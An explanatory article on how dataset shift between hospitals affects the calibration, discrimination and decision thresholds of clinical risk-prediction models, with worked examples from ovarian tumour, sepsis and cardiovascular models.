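# Dataset shift between hospitals and the transfer of clinical decision thresholds

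## Risk scores, calibration and kinds of dataset shift

A clinical classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates, from a patient's health record, how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. Hospitals use such models to raise alerts, select patients for further tests and plan treatment. Someone must also choose the decision threshold, the estimated risk at which staff should act, and often does so with data from the hospital where the model was developed (the source hospital). A second hospital that adopts both the model and the threshold (the target hospital) may treat older or sicker patients, order tests at different times, or record diagnoses differently. Dataset shift is any such difference between the data used to develop a model and the data on which it later runs. It can cause a threshold that worked at the source hospital to miss more patients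 or raise more false alerts at the target hospital.

### From a patient's record to an alert

A hypothetical 71-year-old patient on a general ward has a temperature of 38.9 °C, a heart rate of 112 and a raised blood lactate. The record system passes these four values, called predictors, to a logistic regression model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In this example, the model starts from a constant of −4.5 and adds 0.9 for age, 0.8 for temperature, 0.6 for heart rate and 0.7 for lactate. The total, −1.5, is the log-odds of sepsis, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of sepsis. The patient's risk score is therefore p = 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. If the hospital has set its threshold at 15%, the nurse gets an alert.

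A neural network takes more steps to compute its number, but the last step is the same. The number doesn't have to be a probability. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write the score as a function s(x) of the record x and allow it to take any real value; a threshold then turns it into a yes or a no. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient really has sepsis and 0 if not. Staff usually learn the outcome only later, so evaluating a model requires past patients whose outcomes are on file.

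### Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can sort its patients into four groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) does this for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, commonly with a threshold of 10%. The counts come from 894 women whose data were not used to develop the model.

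| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The event rate is the share of patients who have the condition, 434/894 or 49%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, 414/434 or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag, 296/460 or 64%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, 414/578 or 72%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients grouped by outcome, but a clinician looking at an alert does not yet know the outcome and so wants to know the PPV. The PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is among the hospital's patients.

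Each of these figures applies to a single threshold, and the same model would produce a different table at 5% or 20%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) covers all thresholds together. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity as the threshold varies, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random patient with the event has a higher score than a random patient without it. The 434 malignant and 460 benign cases form 199,640 such pairs. ADNEX's AUROC was 0.91, so it ranked about 182,000 of them correctly. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. This ability to rank is called discrimination.

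None of these measures takes account of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Net benefit does. With N patients and a threshold t, expressed as a probability, it is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP counts the true positives (flagged, with the event) and FP the false positives (flagged, without it). At a threshold of 10% the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. ADNEX then has a net benefit of 0.443, against 0.428 for advanced surgery on all 894 women and 0 for advanced surgery on none. The gain over operating on everyone is equivalent to about 1.4 more true positives per 100 women at no cost in false ones. That is a modest gain for a model with an AUROC of 0.91, and it reflects how many of these women had cancer in the first place.

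### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 10 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a risk of 10% have the event, and likewise for every other predicted risk. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | s(x) = r) = r for every risk r. A calibration curve plots the observed share of events against the predicted risk, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal.

The simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events that occurred divided by the sum of all predicted risks. ADNEX's predicted risks for the 894 women added up to roughly 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer. The ratio was therefore 1.23, meaning the model underestimated risk on average. A ratio below 1 would mean it overestimated risk.

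Two further measures come from regressing the outcome on the model's own predictions, on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the event = a + log-odds of the predicted risk

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration intercept is a in the first equation, where the predictions enter with a fixed weight of 1. Its ideal value is 0. A positive intercept means that the predicted risks are too low on average, and a negative one means that they are too high. ADNEX's intercept of 0.81 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.2, which would correct a predicted risk of 10% to 20%. The calibration slope is b in the second equation, and its ideal value is 1. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event 75% of the time, and those with a predicted 10% have it 25% of the time. The predictions are then too extreme at both ends, which often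 happens when developers fit a complicated model to too few patients (overfitting). ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so the spread of its predicted risks was about right, although they were too low on average.

Good discrimination does not guarantee that predicted risks are accurate or that a decision threshold will work. Suppose ten of 100 patients have the event, and a model assigns a risk of 30% to each of those ten and 10% to each of the other ninety. The AUROC is 1, and a 20% threshold flags exactly the ten patients who have the event. If every predicted risk is halved, to 15% and 5%, the order of the patients does not change, so the AUROC is still 1. But the model now predicts six events when ten occur, and the 20% threshold flags nobody, so sensitivity falls from 100% to zero.

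Adjusting ADNEX's risks had a similar but less drastic effect. When Van Calster and colleagues fitted them to the outcomes of the 894 women, the AUROC stayed at 0.911. At the unchanged threshold of 10%, sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%.

Two models with similar AUROCs can also differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, a negligible difference. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. A hospital that compared the two on AUROC alone would have had a slight reason to prefer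 NICE Framingham, despite its poorer calibration.

A model can also fail in the opposite way. As Flores and colleagues point out, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it cannot tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

In medicine, the term "dataset shift" became familiar partly through *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021). Their main example is the University of Michigan Hospital, which in April 2020 switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The model was raising spurious alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean. Finlayson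 and colleagues define dataset shift as occurring when a system underperforms because its development data differ from the data in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), requires only that the joint distribution of records and outcomes differ between the two settings, whether or not performance suffers. This wider definition suits a hospital that is still deciding whether to adopt a model, since the hospital can look for differences before they cause problems.

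The joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of each combination of record X and outcome Y. There are two ways to take it apart:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the factorization P(X)P(Y|X), P(X) is the mix of records at the hospital and P(Y|X) is the risk of the event for a patient with a given record, which a classifier is trained to estimate. In P(Y)P(X|Y), P(Y) is the event rate and P(X|Y) is the distribution of records among patients with the event and among those without it. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

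**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues mention an urban hospital that takes over primary care practices in a rural area. Its inpatients may now be older, for example, but if a 71-year-old with given findings has the same risk as before, only the mix of patients has changed. A model that estimated those risks correctly will still do so. It may flag a larger or smaller share of patients, though, and its AUROC can fall if the new patients are more alike and so harder to rank. Covariate shift can also expose errors the model always had, when a kind of patient who was rare in the development data becomes common.

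**Label shift**, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. This would be pure label shift if malignant tumours had the same distribution of features in both kinds of centre, and benign tumours did too.

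**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the same record corresponds to a different risk. For example, newer high-sensitivity blood tests detect much smaller amounts of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An entry of "troponin detectable" is therefore weaker evidence of a heart attack at a hospital that uses a newer test than at one that uses an older test.

When the event rate rises but P(X|Y) stays the same, Bayes' theorem implies that a patient with a given record has a higher risk, so label shift changes P(Y|X) too. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) distinguish concept shift from label shift by requiring that P(X|Y) also changes. Under label shift, every patient's odds change by the same factor, and a hospital that knows both event rates can correct for it. No general correction exists for an arbitrary concept shift,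 and González and colleagues conclude that a model can adapt to one only by further learning, possibly from new cases with known outcomes. They also note that a model cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two groups of patients that differ by label shift. If the source and target hospitals differ in this way, we should expect a model that is well calibrated at the source to be poorly calibrated at the target.

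Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered combinations of these shifts rarer than the pure forms and impossible to solve. Between hospitals, though, combinations look like the normal case. The ovarian tumour centres differed in patient age and lesion size as well as event rate. Among the nine largest, mean age ranged from 43 to 56 years and the median diameter of the largest lesion from 49 to 70 mm. Recording varied as well. In another study of ovarian tumours, with 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, the share of patients listed as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the examining clinician. A follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, so a "no" in that field did not always mean the same thing.

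A model for coronary artery disease was developed with data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, Austria, 44% did. Label shift alone would have made the model's predicted risks too low there, but they were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). Overfitting may explain part of the slope. The remaining miscalibration suggests that the recorded characteristics of Innsbruck's patients led the model to overestimate their risk, either because of concept shift or because the model had never been accurate for such patients. A correction based only on the two disease rates would have raised risks that were already too high.

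### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the population it was developed on, for instance by holding back a random part of the data. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, time or setting.

Internal validation shows almost nothing about whether predicted risks will be too high or too low elsewhere, because the average predicted risk more or less automatically matches the event rate of the development population. A single external validation shows this for only one place. Researchers tested one model for deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report that in a new group, the AUROC would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87 (average 0.77) and the O:E ratio between 0.23 and 1.89 (average 0.65). At the next hospital, the model might therefore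 predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only slightly more than half as many.

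## How decision thresholds are set and when they carry over

The three main ways to set a decision threshold are to weigh the harms and benefits of acting, to aim for a performance figure such as 80% sensitivity, and to work back from the number of alerts staff can handle. A hospital that adopts another hospital's threshold may not know which method produced it, but it needs to find out, because each method relies on different features of the source hospital being the same at the target hospital.

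### Thresholds from harms and benefits

Take a patient whose probability of having a condition is p, and an action such as surgery or a course of antibiotics. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition, and H the net harm of acting on one who does not, each compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when the odds p/(1 − p) equal H/B, which gives the threshold

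t = H/(H + B)

Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended it to cases where a doctor can also order a test. The extended rule has two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile only for patients whose risk lies between them.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the formula to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. Their estimates are 95 for a malignant tumour that doctors miss, 15 for one that they find and treat, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so t = 5/85, or about 6%. For a woman with a 10% risk of cancer, the expected harm is 6 with surgery (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5) and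 9.5 without it.

The formula does not include the event rate or the distribution of scores. This kind of threshold carries over if H and B are the same at both hospitals and a score of t corresponds to an actual risk of t at both.

Harms and benefits vary. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists for specialist care are long, a false positive also delays treatment for someone who needs it. If that raised the harm H from 5 to 10, the threshold would rise from 6% to 11%. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from different countries about ADNEX, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon using 40% accepts up to 1.5.

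Calibration can also fail. Among the 894 women in the ADNEX validation, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a real risk of about 20%. A surgeon who wanted to act at a real risk of 10% would have needed a threshold of roughly 5% on the uncorrected score.

The formula also requires putting numbers on harms that are hard to compare, such as a side effect and a missed cancer. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, blame this requirement for the rule's limited use and suggest starting from the patient's risk instead. Given a risk p, acting is worthwhile only if B is at least (1 − p)/p times H. Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics would be justified only if failing to treat were at least about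 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and recommend waiting. A target hospital can check a threshold the same way. A threshold of 10% implies that B is nine times H, and local clinicians can say whether they agree.

### Thresholds from a performance target

Many developers pick the threshold that gives a chosen sensitivity or specificity in their own data. A threshold chosen for 80% sensitivity will also give 80% at the target hospital if scores among patients with the event have the same distribution there, because sensitivity depends only on that distribution. Specificity depends only on the scores of patients without the event, so a threshold chosen for specificity needs their distribution to be the same.

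The event rate does not affect either figure directly, but it has a large effect on what the alerts are worth. Suppose a threshold has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients:

| | Event rate 10% | Event rate 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 1,000 | 250 |
| True alerts | 800 | 200 |
| Missed patients | 200 | 50 |
| False alerts | 900 | 975 |
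| PPV | 47% | 17% |

Nurses at the hospital with the lower event rate would see almost six alerts for each true one, compared with about two at the other hospital, even though the model would have met its sensitivity target at both.

If the event is less common at the target hospital but the features of patients with and without it are distributed as before, the change is pure label shift. A threshold chosen to achieve a given sensitivity still achieves it, but one based on harms and benefits is no longer right because the same score now means a lower risk. Covariate shift can have the opposite effect. If patients at the target hospital arrive earlier in their illness, those with the event may have lower scores, and a smaller proportion of them will reach the threshold. But if the model estimates their risks correctly, the harm–benefit threshold is still right.

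The distribution of scores among patients with a condition can change between hospitals while the distribution among patients without it stays similar. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) reports tests of a neural network at several sites with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The model flagged 7.1% to 7.6% of patients without kidney injury, so specificity barely changed, but it flagged 72.4% to 99.6% of patients with kidney injury. For one sepsis score, the threshold needed for the same sensitivity has ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals.

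Some developers choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The index peaks at a score that is equally common among patients with and without the event. A patient with that score has the average risk, so the Youden threshold of a well-calibrated model equals the event rate. At a hospital with an event rate of 10%, staff would act at a risk of 10%, whether the action was a blood test or major surgery. If label shift reduced the event rate to 2.5%, the index would still peak at the same score, but that score would now correspond to a risk of 2.5%. At the threshold, staff would go from accepting nine false alerts for each true one to accepting 39, even though no one had chosen to make that change.

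Minimizing the total number of errors has a similar flaw, since it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. In the ADNEX data that Wynants and colleagues used, sensitivity was 88% at the threshold with the fewest errors (31%) and 98% at their harm-based threshold of 6%. They also warn that a threshold fitted to one sample may not be the best in another sample from the same population, particularly if the samples are small. Chance can therefore explain part of the difference between two hospitals' "optimal" thresholds.

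Van Calster and colleagues argue that even a target that sounds clinical, such as finding at least 90% of cancers, has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold it requires can vary widely with specificity and the event rate. A target for PPV is closer to what clinicians want to know. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme that shows clinical teams, among other options, the thresholds at which one alert in two or one in three is correct. But PPV depends on the event rate and on the score distributions of patients with and without the event, so a threshold chosen this way is even less likely to transfer.

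### Thresholds from capacity

A ward with one rapid-response nurse may be able to follow up only 20 alerts a day, however many patients are at risk. Its threshold is then the score that produces 20 alerts a day. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on AI monitoring in intensive care, recommends agreeing on such a limit before training the model. In its example, a system scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. Alerting on 5% of them would give six alerts a day. If the staff will tolerate only two, the threshold must be high enough to flag no more than 1.7% of scores.

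*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021) applies the same idea to palliative care. It plots the share of admitted patients whom a model would flag at each threshold and marks 5% to 20% as a reasonable workload. Flagging 10% would have produced an average of six alerts a day over a year at two hospital sites.

A capacity threshold carries over if both hospitals score the same number of patients and have the same overall distribution of scores, counting patients with and without the event together. Calibration does not affect the number of alerts, but the event rate does, because patients with the event tend to have higher scores. Suppose the hospital with the 10% event rate scores 118 patients a day. It gets 20 alerts, about nine of them true. With the same number of patients, the hospital with the 2.5% event rate gets 14 alerts, two or three of them true. Its staff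 could lower the threshold to get 20 alerts, but the extra alerts would be for patients at lower risk than the first 14.

Acting on patients whose risk is below H/(H + B) would harm them on average, so meeting a budget does not justify it. If capacity is scarce, some patients above that risk will not receive the intervention. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculated how much a limit such as three free intensive care beds reduces the benefit of a hypothetical model for admitting patients. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the lost benefit, but made each false positive worse. Two hospitals with identical patients but different numbers of beds could therefore have good reason to use different thresholds.

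### When using a model is worse than not using it

However the threshold was set, a hospital can use net benefit, TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t), to check whether acting on the alerts does more good than treating everyone or no one. Because t is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile, the weight t/(1 − t) equals H/B. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the event rate, and this is positive only if t is below π. Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), proposed plotting net benefit against t for the model, treating everyone, and treating no one. This plot, called a decision curve, requires only the model's test data and a range of reasonable thresholds.

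Suppose, for the hospitals with event rates of 10% and 2.5%, that the model was well calibrated at the first and the threshold was a risk of 20%, so that one true alert is worth four false ones. Net benefit at the first hospital is (800 − 900/4)/10,000 = 0.0575. At the second it is (200 − 975/4)/10,000 = −0.0044, so patients would be better off if the hospital switched the alert off. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged, but the model overestimates risk there. By Bayes' theorem, patients with a score of 20% have a real risk of only 5.5%, and a real risk of 20% corresponds to a score of about 52%.

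A model that underestimates risk does harm by flagging too few patients. At a hypothetical third hospital, 3,000 of 10,000 patients have the event, and acting is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more. Because the model's predictions are too low, it flags only 1,800 of the 3,000, along with 350 patients without the event. Its net benefit is 0.176, compared with 0.222 for treating everyone.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple check for each failure. A model is better than treating no one exactly when its PPV is above t, and better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged patients is below t. In the overestimation example, the model failed the first check because its PPV was 17% and t was 20%. In the underestimation example, it failed the second because 1,200 of the 7,850 unflagged patients, or 15%, had the event and t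 was 10%. A hospital can make both checks with a short list of past patients and their outcomes, although in a small sample a model may pass or fail by chance.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients at a time to see which kinds of miscalibration make a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Overestimating risk sometimes made a model worse than treating no one at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimating risk sometimes made it worse than treating everyone at thresholds below the event rate. Predictions that were too extreme could do both. Predictions that were not extreme enough reduced net benefit, but never below that of either policy. Miscalibration did less damage when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the event rate.

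Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in a real transfer between hospitals. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to contain only benign tissue. They developed a model to predict benign tissue using data from 150 patients at the Norwegian Radium Hospital, where 52% had it, and tested the model on 315 patients at Indiana University Medical Center, where 27% did. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope in Indiana was 0.53. At thresholds up to 15%, the model was worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than assuming that none did. Recalibration removed the harm, but they fitted and tested the correction on the same Indiana patients, which overstates the benefit.

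Published models have been harmful at thresholds that doctors might use. NICE Framingham, a cardiovascular model that overestimated risk in British patients, was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, and 20% was the usual threshold for preventive treatment. The Sunnybrook prostate cancer model had a higher AUROC than the model it was compared with, 0.67 against 0.61, according to *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023). But it underestimated risk, and Van Calster and Vickers note that at some thresholds below the event rate of 41% it was worse than assuming that every man had cancer.

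### Calibration around the thresholds in use

If a hospital acts at a single threshold, errors elsewhere on the scale may not matter. With a threshold of 10%, a patient whose real risk is 60% gets the same alert whether the model predicts 40% or 90%. Flores and colleagues therefore argue that a model needs to be calibrated only at the threshold in use, meaning that patients' real risk must be on the same side of the threshold as their predicted risk. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise reports that net benefit is most sensitive to miscalibration of risks close to the treatment threshold.

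The condition has to hold at every score, not just on average above and below the threshold. Hoessly's checks use those averages, so a model can pass them and still flag some patients who should not be flagged. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite a miscalibrated model that did better than both simple policies but would still have improved substantially with correction.

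A developer who does not know the target hospital's event rate needs the model to be calibrated over a wider band of scores. Suppose a model is well calibrated at an event rate of 10%, acting is worthwhile once the risk reaches 10%, and the target hospital's event rate could be between 5% and 20%. If label shift is the only difference, the correct threshold on the original score, by Bayes' theorem, ranges from 19% at an event rate of 5% to 4.7% at an event rate of 20%. Predictions need to be accurate only within that band. Flores and colleagues propose a measure that averages net benefit over such a range of event rates, after adjusting the scores for each one. Clinicians supply the lowest and highest plausible rates, and the average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of the event rate.

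A model predicting deaths in American intensive care units illustrates the approach. The model had a noticeably higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The sample was too small to support general conclusions about either group, but the example shows how comparing AUROCs could make a model look better for the group in which a fixed threshold works worse.

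The argument is sound for a yes-or-no alert, but only if the threshold is known in advance and label shift is the only difference between the hospitals. Label shift was not the only difference for the coronary model in Innsbruck. Hospitals also find new uses for scores. A hospital that orders a test at 5% risk and starts treatment at 30% needs accurate risks around both thresholds. When a doctor tells a patient the predicted risk so that they can decide together, as Wynants and colleagues recommend for couples with fertility problems, each patient may have a different threshold, so the model has to be well calibrated across the whole range of risks it predicts.

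## Differences in patient populations

The easiest difference to see between two hospitals is how common the condition is. This difference is also the simplest to correct for, provided that patients with the condition have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, and so do patients without it.

### Correcting for label shift

At a hospital with event rate π, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a patient with record x has the event:

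P(Y = 1|x) / P(Y = 0|x) = [P(x|Y = 1) / P(x|Y = 0)] × π/(1 − π)

The ratio in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the record is among patients with the event than among those without it. Under label shift it is the same at both hospitals, so it cancels when we divide the target hospital's equation by the source hospital's:

odds at target = odds at source × [π_T/(1 − π_T)] / [π_S/(1 − π_S)]

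*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two outcomes, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives one for any number of outcomes. Elkan stresses that his formula concerns true probabilities. A hospital can apply it to a model's scores only if those scores were well calibrated at the source hospital.

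For a source event rate of 10% the prior odds are 1/9, and for a target event rate of 2.5% they are 1/39. The correction factor is therefore 9/39, or 0.231. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25 at the source hospital and 0.25 × 0.231 = 0.058 at the target, a real risk of 5.5%. A real risk of 20% at the target corresponds to source odds of 0.25/0.231 = 1.083, or a score of 52%. The target hospital can correct every score and keep its 20% threshold, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 52%. Both methods flag the same patients. Dividing each score by four, the ratio of the event rates, works only for low risks. It would turn a score of 80% into 20%, when the correct figure is 48%.

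Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. It also adds a constant to the log-odds, so a target hospital that tested the uncorrected model would find a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 0.231, or −1.47. A model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy came close to this pattern at a hospital where the complication was less common. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports an AUROC of 0.71 in the development data and 0.72 at the new hospital, where the slope was 1.13 and the intercept −1.04. With only 100 patients and 25 events, other explanations are possible.

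The same correction is needed when developers choose the event rate in their data. Flores and colleagues note that many medical models learn from data in which patients with and without the condition are more evenly balanced than in practice. If half the patients in the development data had the condition, a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of 2.5% at a hospital where 2.5% of patients have it. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on data where one class made up 10% of cases. Correcting the outputs with the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also devised a way to estimate these frequencies without outcome labels.

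### When the event rate is a poor guide

Flores and colleagues consider label shift a reasonable assumption when the condition causes the findings in the record, as pneumonia causes fever and cough. It is less reasonable when the findings precede the condition, as smoking precedes a heart attack. A region with fewer smokers will have fewer heart attacks, but a smoker there may have the same risk as a smoker elsewhere. In that case, the heart attack rate differs because the mix of patients differs, and multiplying everyone's odds by a factor to match the local rate would make correct predictions wrong.

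The assumption also fails if the target hospital's cases are milder. Their records then look more like those of patients without the condition, so a high score is weaker evidence of disease than at the source hospital, and a low score is weaker evidence against it. After the correction, predicted risks would be too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom.

Karlsen, Dreisler and colleagues (2026) give an example from Denmark in *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*. They calculated ADNEX risks for 587 women with ovarian masses at general gynaecology units and practices, where 7.5% of the masses were malignant, and for 379 women at a tertiary hospital's specialist units, where 44% were. Of the 44 malignant tumours in general care, 32 were borderline or stage I, compared with 75 of the 166 at the specialist units. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged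 73% of malignant tumours and 16% of benign tumours in general care, compared with 92% and 51% at the specialist units.

Part of that gap arises because ADNEX uses the type of centre as a predictor. But the cancers were also at different stages, and the benign tumours probably differed too. Danish doctors mainly use an older risk score to decide which women to refer to specialists, so a benign tumour that reaches a specialist unit has often already looked suspicious. Even with centre type as a predictor, similar scores corresponded to different rates of malignancy in the two settings. Among women with a predicted risk from 5% up to 20%, 13 of 117 had a malignant tumour in general care, compared with 21 of 83 at the specialist units.

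### Covariate shift

A model that estimates every patient's risk correctly needs no correction for covariate shift, but its performance figures can still differ greatly between hospitals. For example, two hospitals might use a hypothetical model that exactly predicts the risks of three kinds of patient, which are 2%, 10% and 42%, and both might raise an alert at 20%.

| | Source hospital | Target hospital |
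|---|---|---|
| Patients at 2% risk | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients at 10% risk | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Patients at 42% risk | 1,500 | 500 |
| Patients with the event | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 1,500 | 500 |
| True alerts | 630 | 210 |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 21% |
| PPV | 42% | 42% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The event rate is 10% at both hospitals, and the model is perfectly calibrated at both. Yet the target hospital gets a third as many alerts as the source hospital and misses 790 patients with the event, compared with 370 at the source. A 20% threshold based on harms and benefits is still right, because most of the missed patients had a risk of only 10%. But a hospital that adopted the threshold for its 63% sensitivity would miss far more events than it expected.

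In practice, no model gets every patient's risk right. A logistic regression may assume that the log-odds of an event rise in a straight line with age, and the line will fit best at the ages where the source hospital had most of its patients. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 10% for all age groups, which is correct except for patients over 85, whose real risk is 20%. If 100 of the source hospital's 10,000 patients are over 85, the model underpredicts by ten events out of about 1,000, which nobody is likely to notice. If 2,000 of a target hospital's 10,000 patients are over 85, it underpredicts by 200 events, and the O:E ratio is 1.2. A threshold of 15% may flag hardly any of these older patients, although their average risk is 20%.

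In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) describe a way to estimate a model's average error at a new hospital before it is used there. The method relies partly on reweighting the source hospital's patients. If patients over 85 are 20 times as common at the target hospital, each one in the source data counts 20 times in the average. The source data must therefore include every kind of patient the target hospital treats, since a source hospital that saw nobody over 85 has no errors for that group to reweight. The method also requires patients with the same record to have the same risk at both hospitals, which the target hospital cannot check without its own outcome data.

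### Case mix and the AUROC

The AUROC fell in the three-group example because the target hospital's patients were more alike. In most pairs of one patient with the event and one without, both patients came from the 10% group, and no model can rank two patients with identical records. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, show the effect in a simulation with a single predictor. The predictor had the same effect on risk in the development and validation populations, but its standard deviation was a quarter smaller in the validation population. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, even though nothing was wrong with the model.

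They also simulated the reverse. The validation patients varied more, which makes ranking easier, but the predictor had a weaker effect than the model assumed. The two changes cancelled out, so the AUROC stayed at 0.92. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have concluded the model had transferred perfectly.

To tell these cases apart, Nieboer and colleagues compare the observed AUROC with two benchmarks:

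- The model-based AUROC is the value to expect at the new hospital if the model's risks are correct. An analyst takes each patient's predicted risk, simulates outcomes from it many times, and calculates the AUROC from the simulated outcomes. A drop from the development AUROC to this figure reflects case mix.
- The refitted AUROC comes from estimating the coefficients again with the new hospital's real outcomes. If it is well above the observed AUROC, the original coefficients are wrong for these patients.

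In the simulation where the AUROC stayed at 0.92, the model-based AUROC was 0.96, and this difference revealed the problem. The refitted AUROC could not reveal it, because refitting a model with a single predictor does not change how it ranks patients.

Nieboer and colleagues developed a model for death within six months of a traumatic brain injury in one set of trial data, where its AUROC was 0.71, and tested it in 14 others, where the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. Two of the lower results, 0.68 and 0.69, had different causes. For the first, the model-based AUROC was 0.69, so a narrower range of patients explained nearly all of the drop. For the second, it was 0.77, so the model should have done much better than it did.

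Case mix usually explains only part of a decline in AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike. The new data came from clinical trials, which often select similar patients, so this share could well be smaller between ordinary hospitals.

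### Comparing the patients before judging the model

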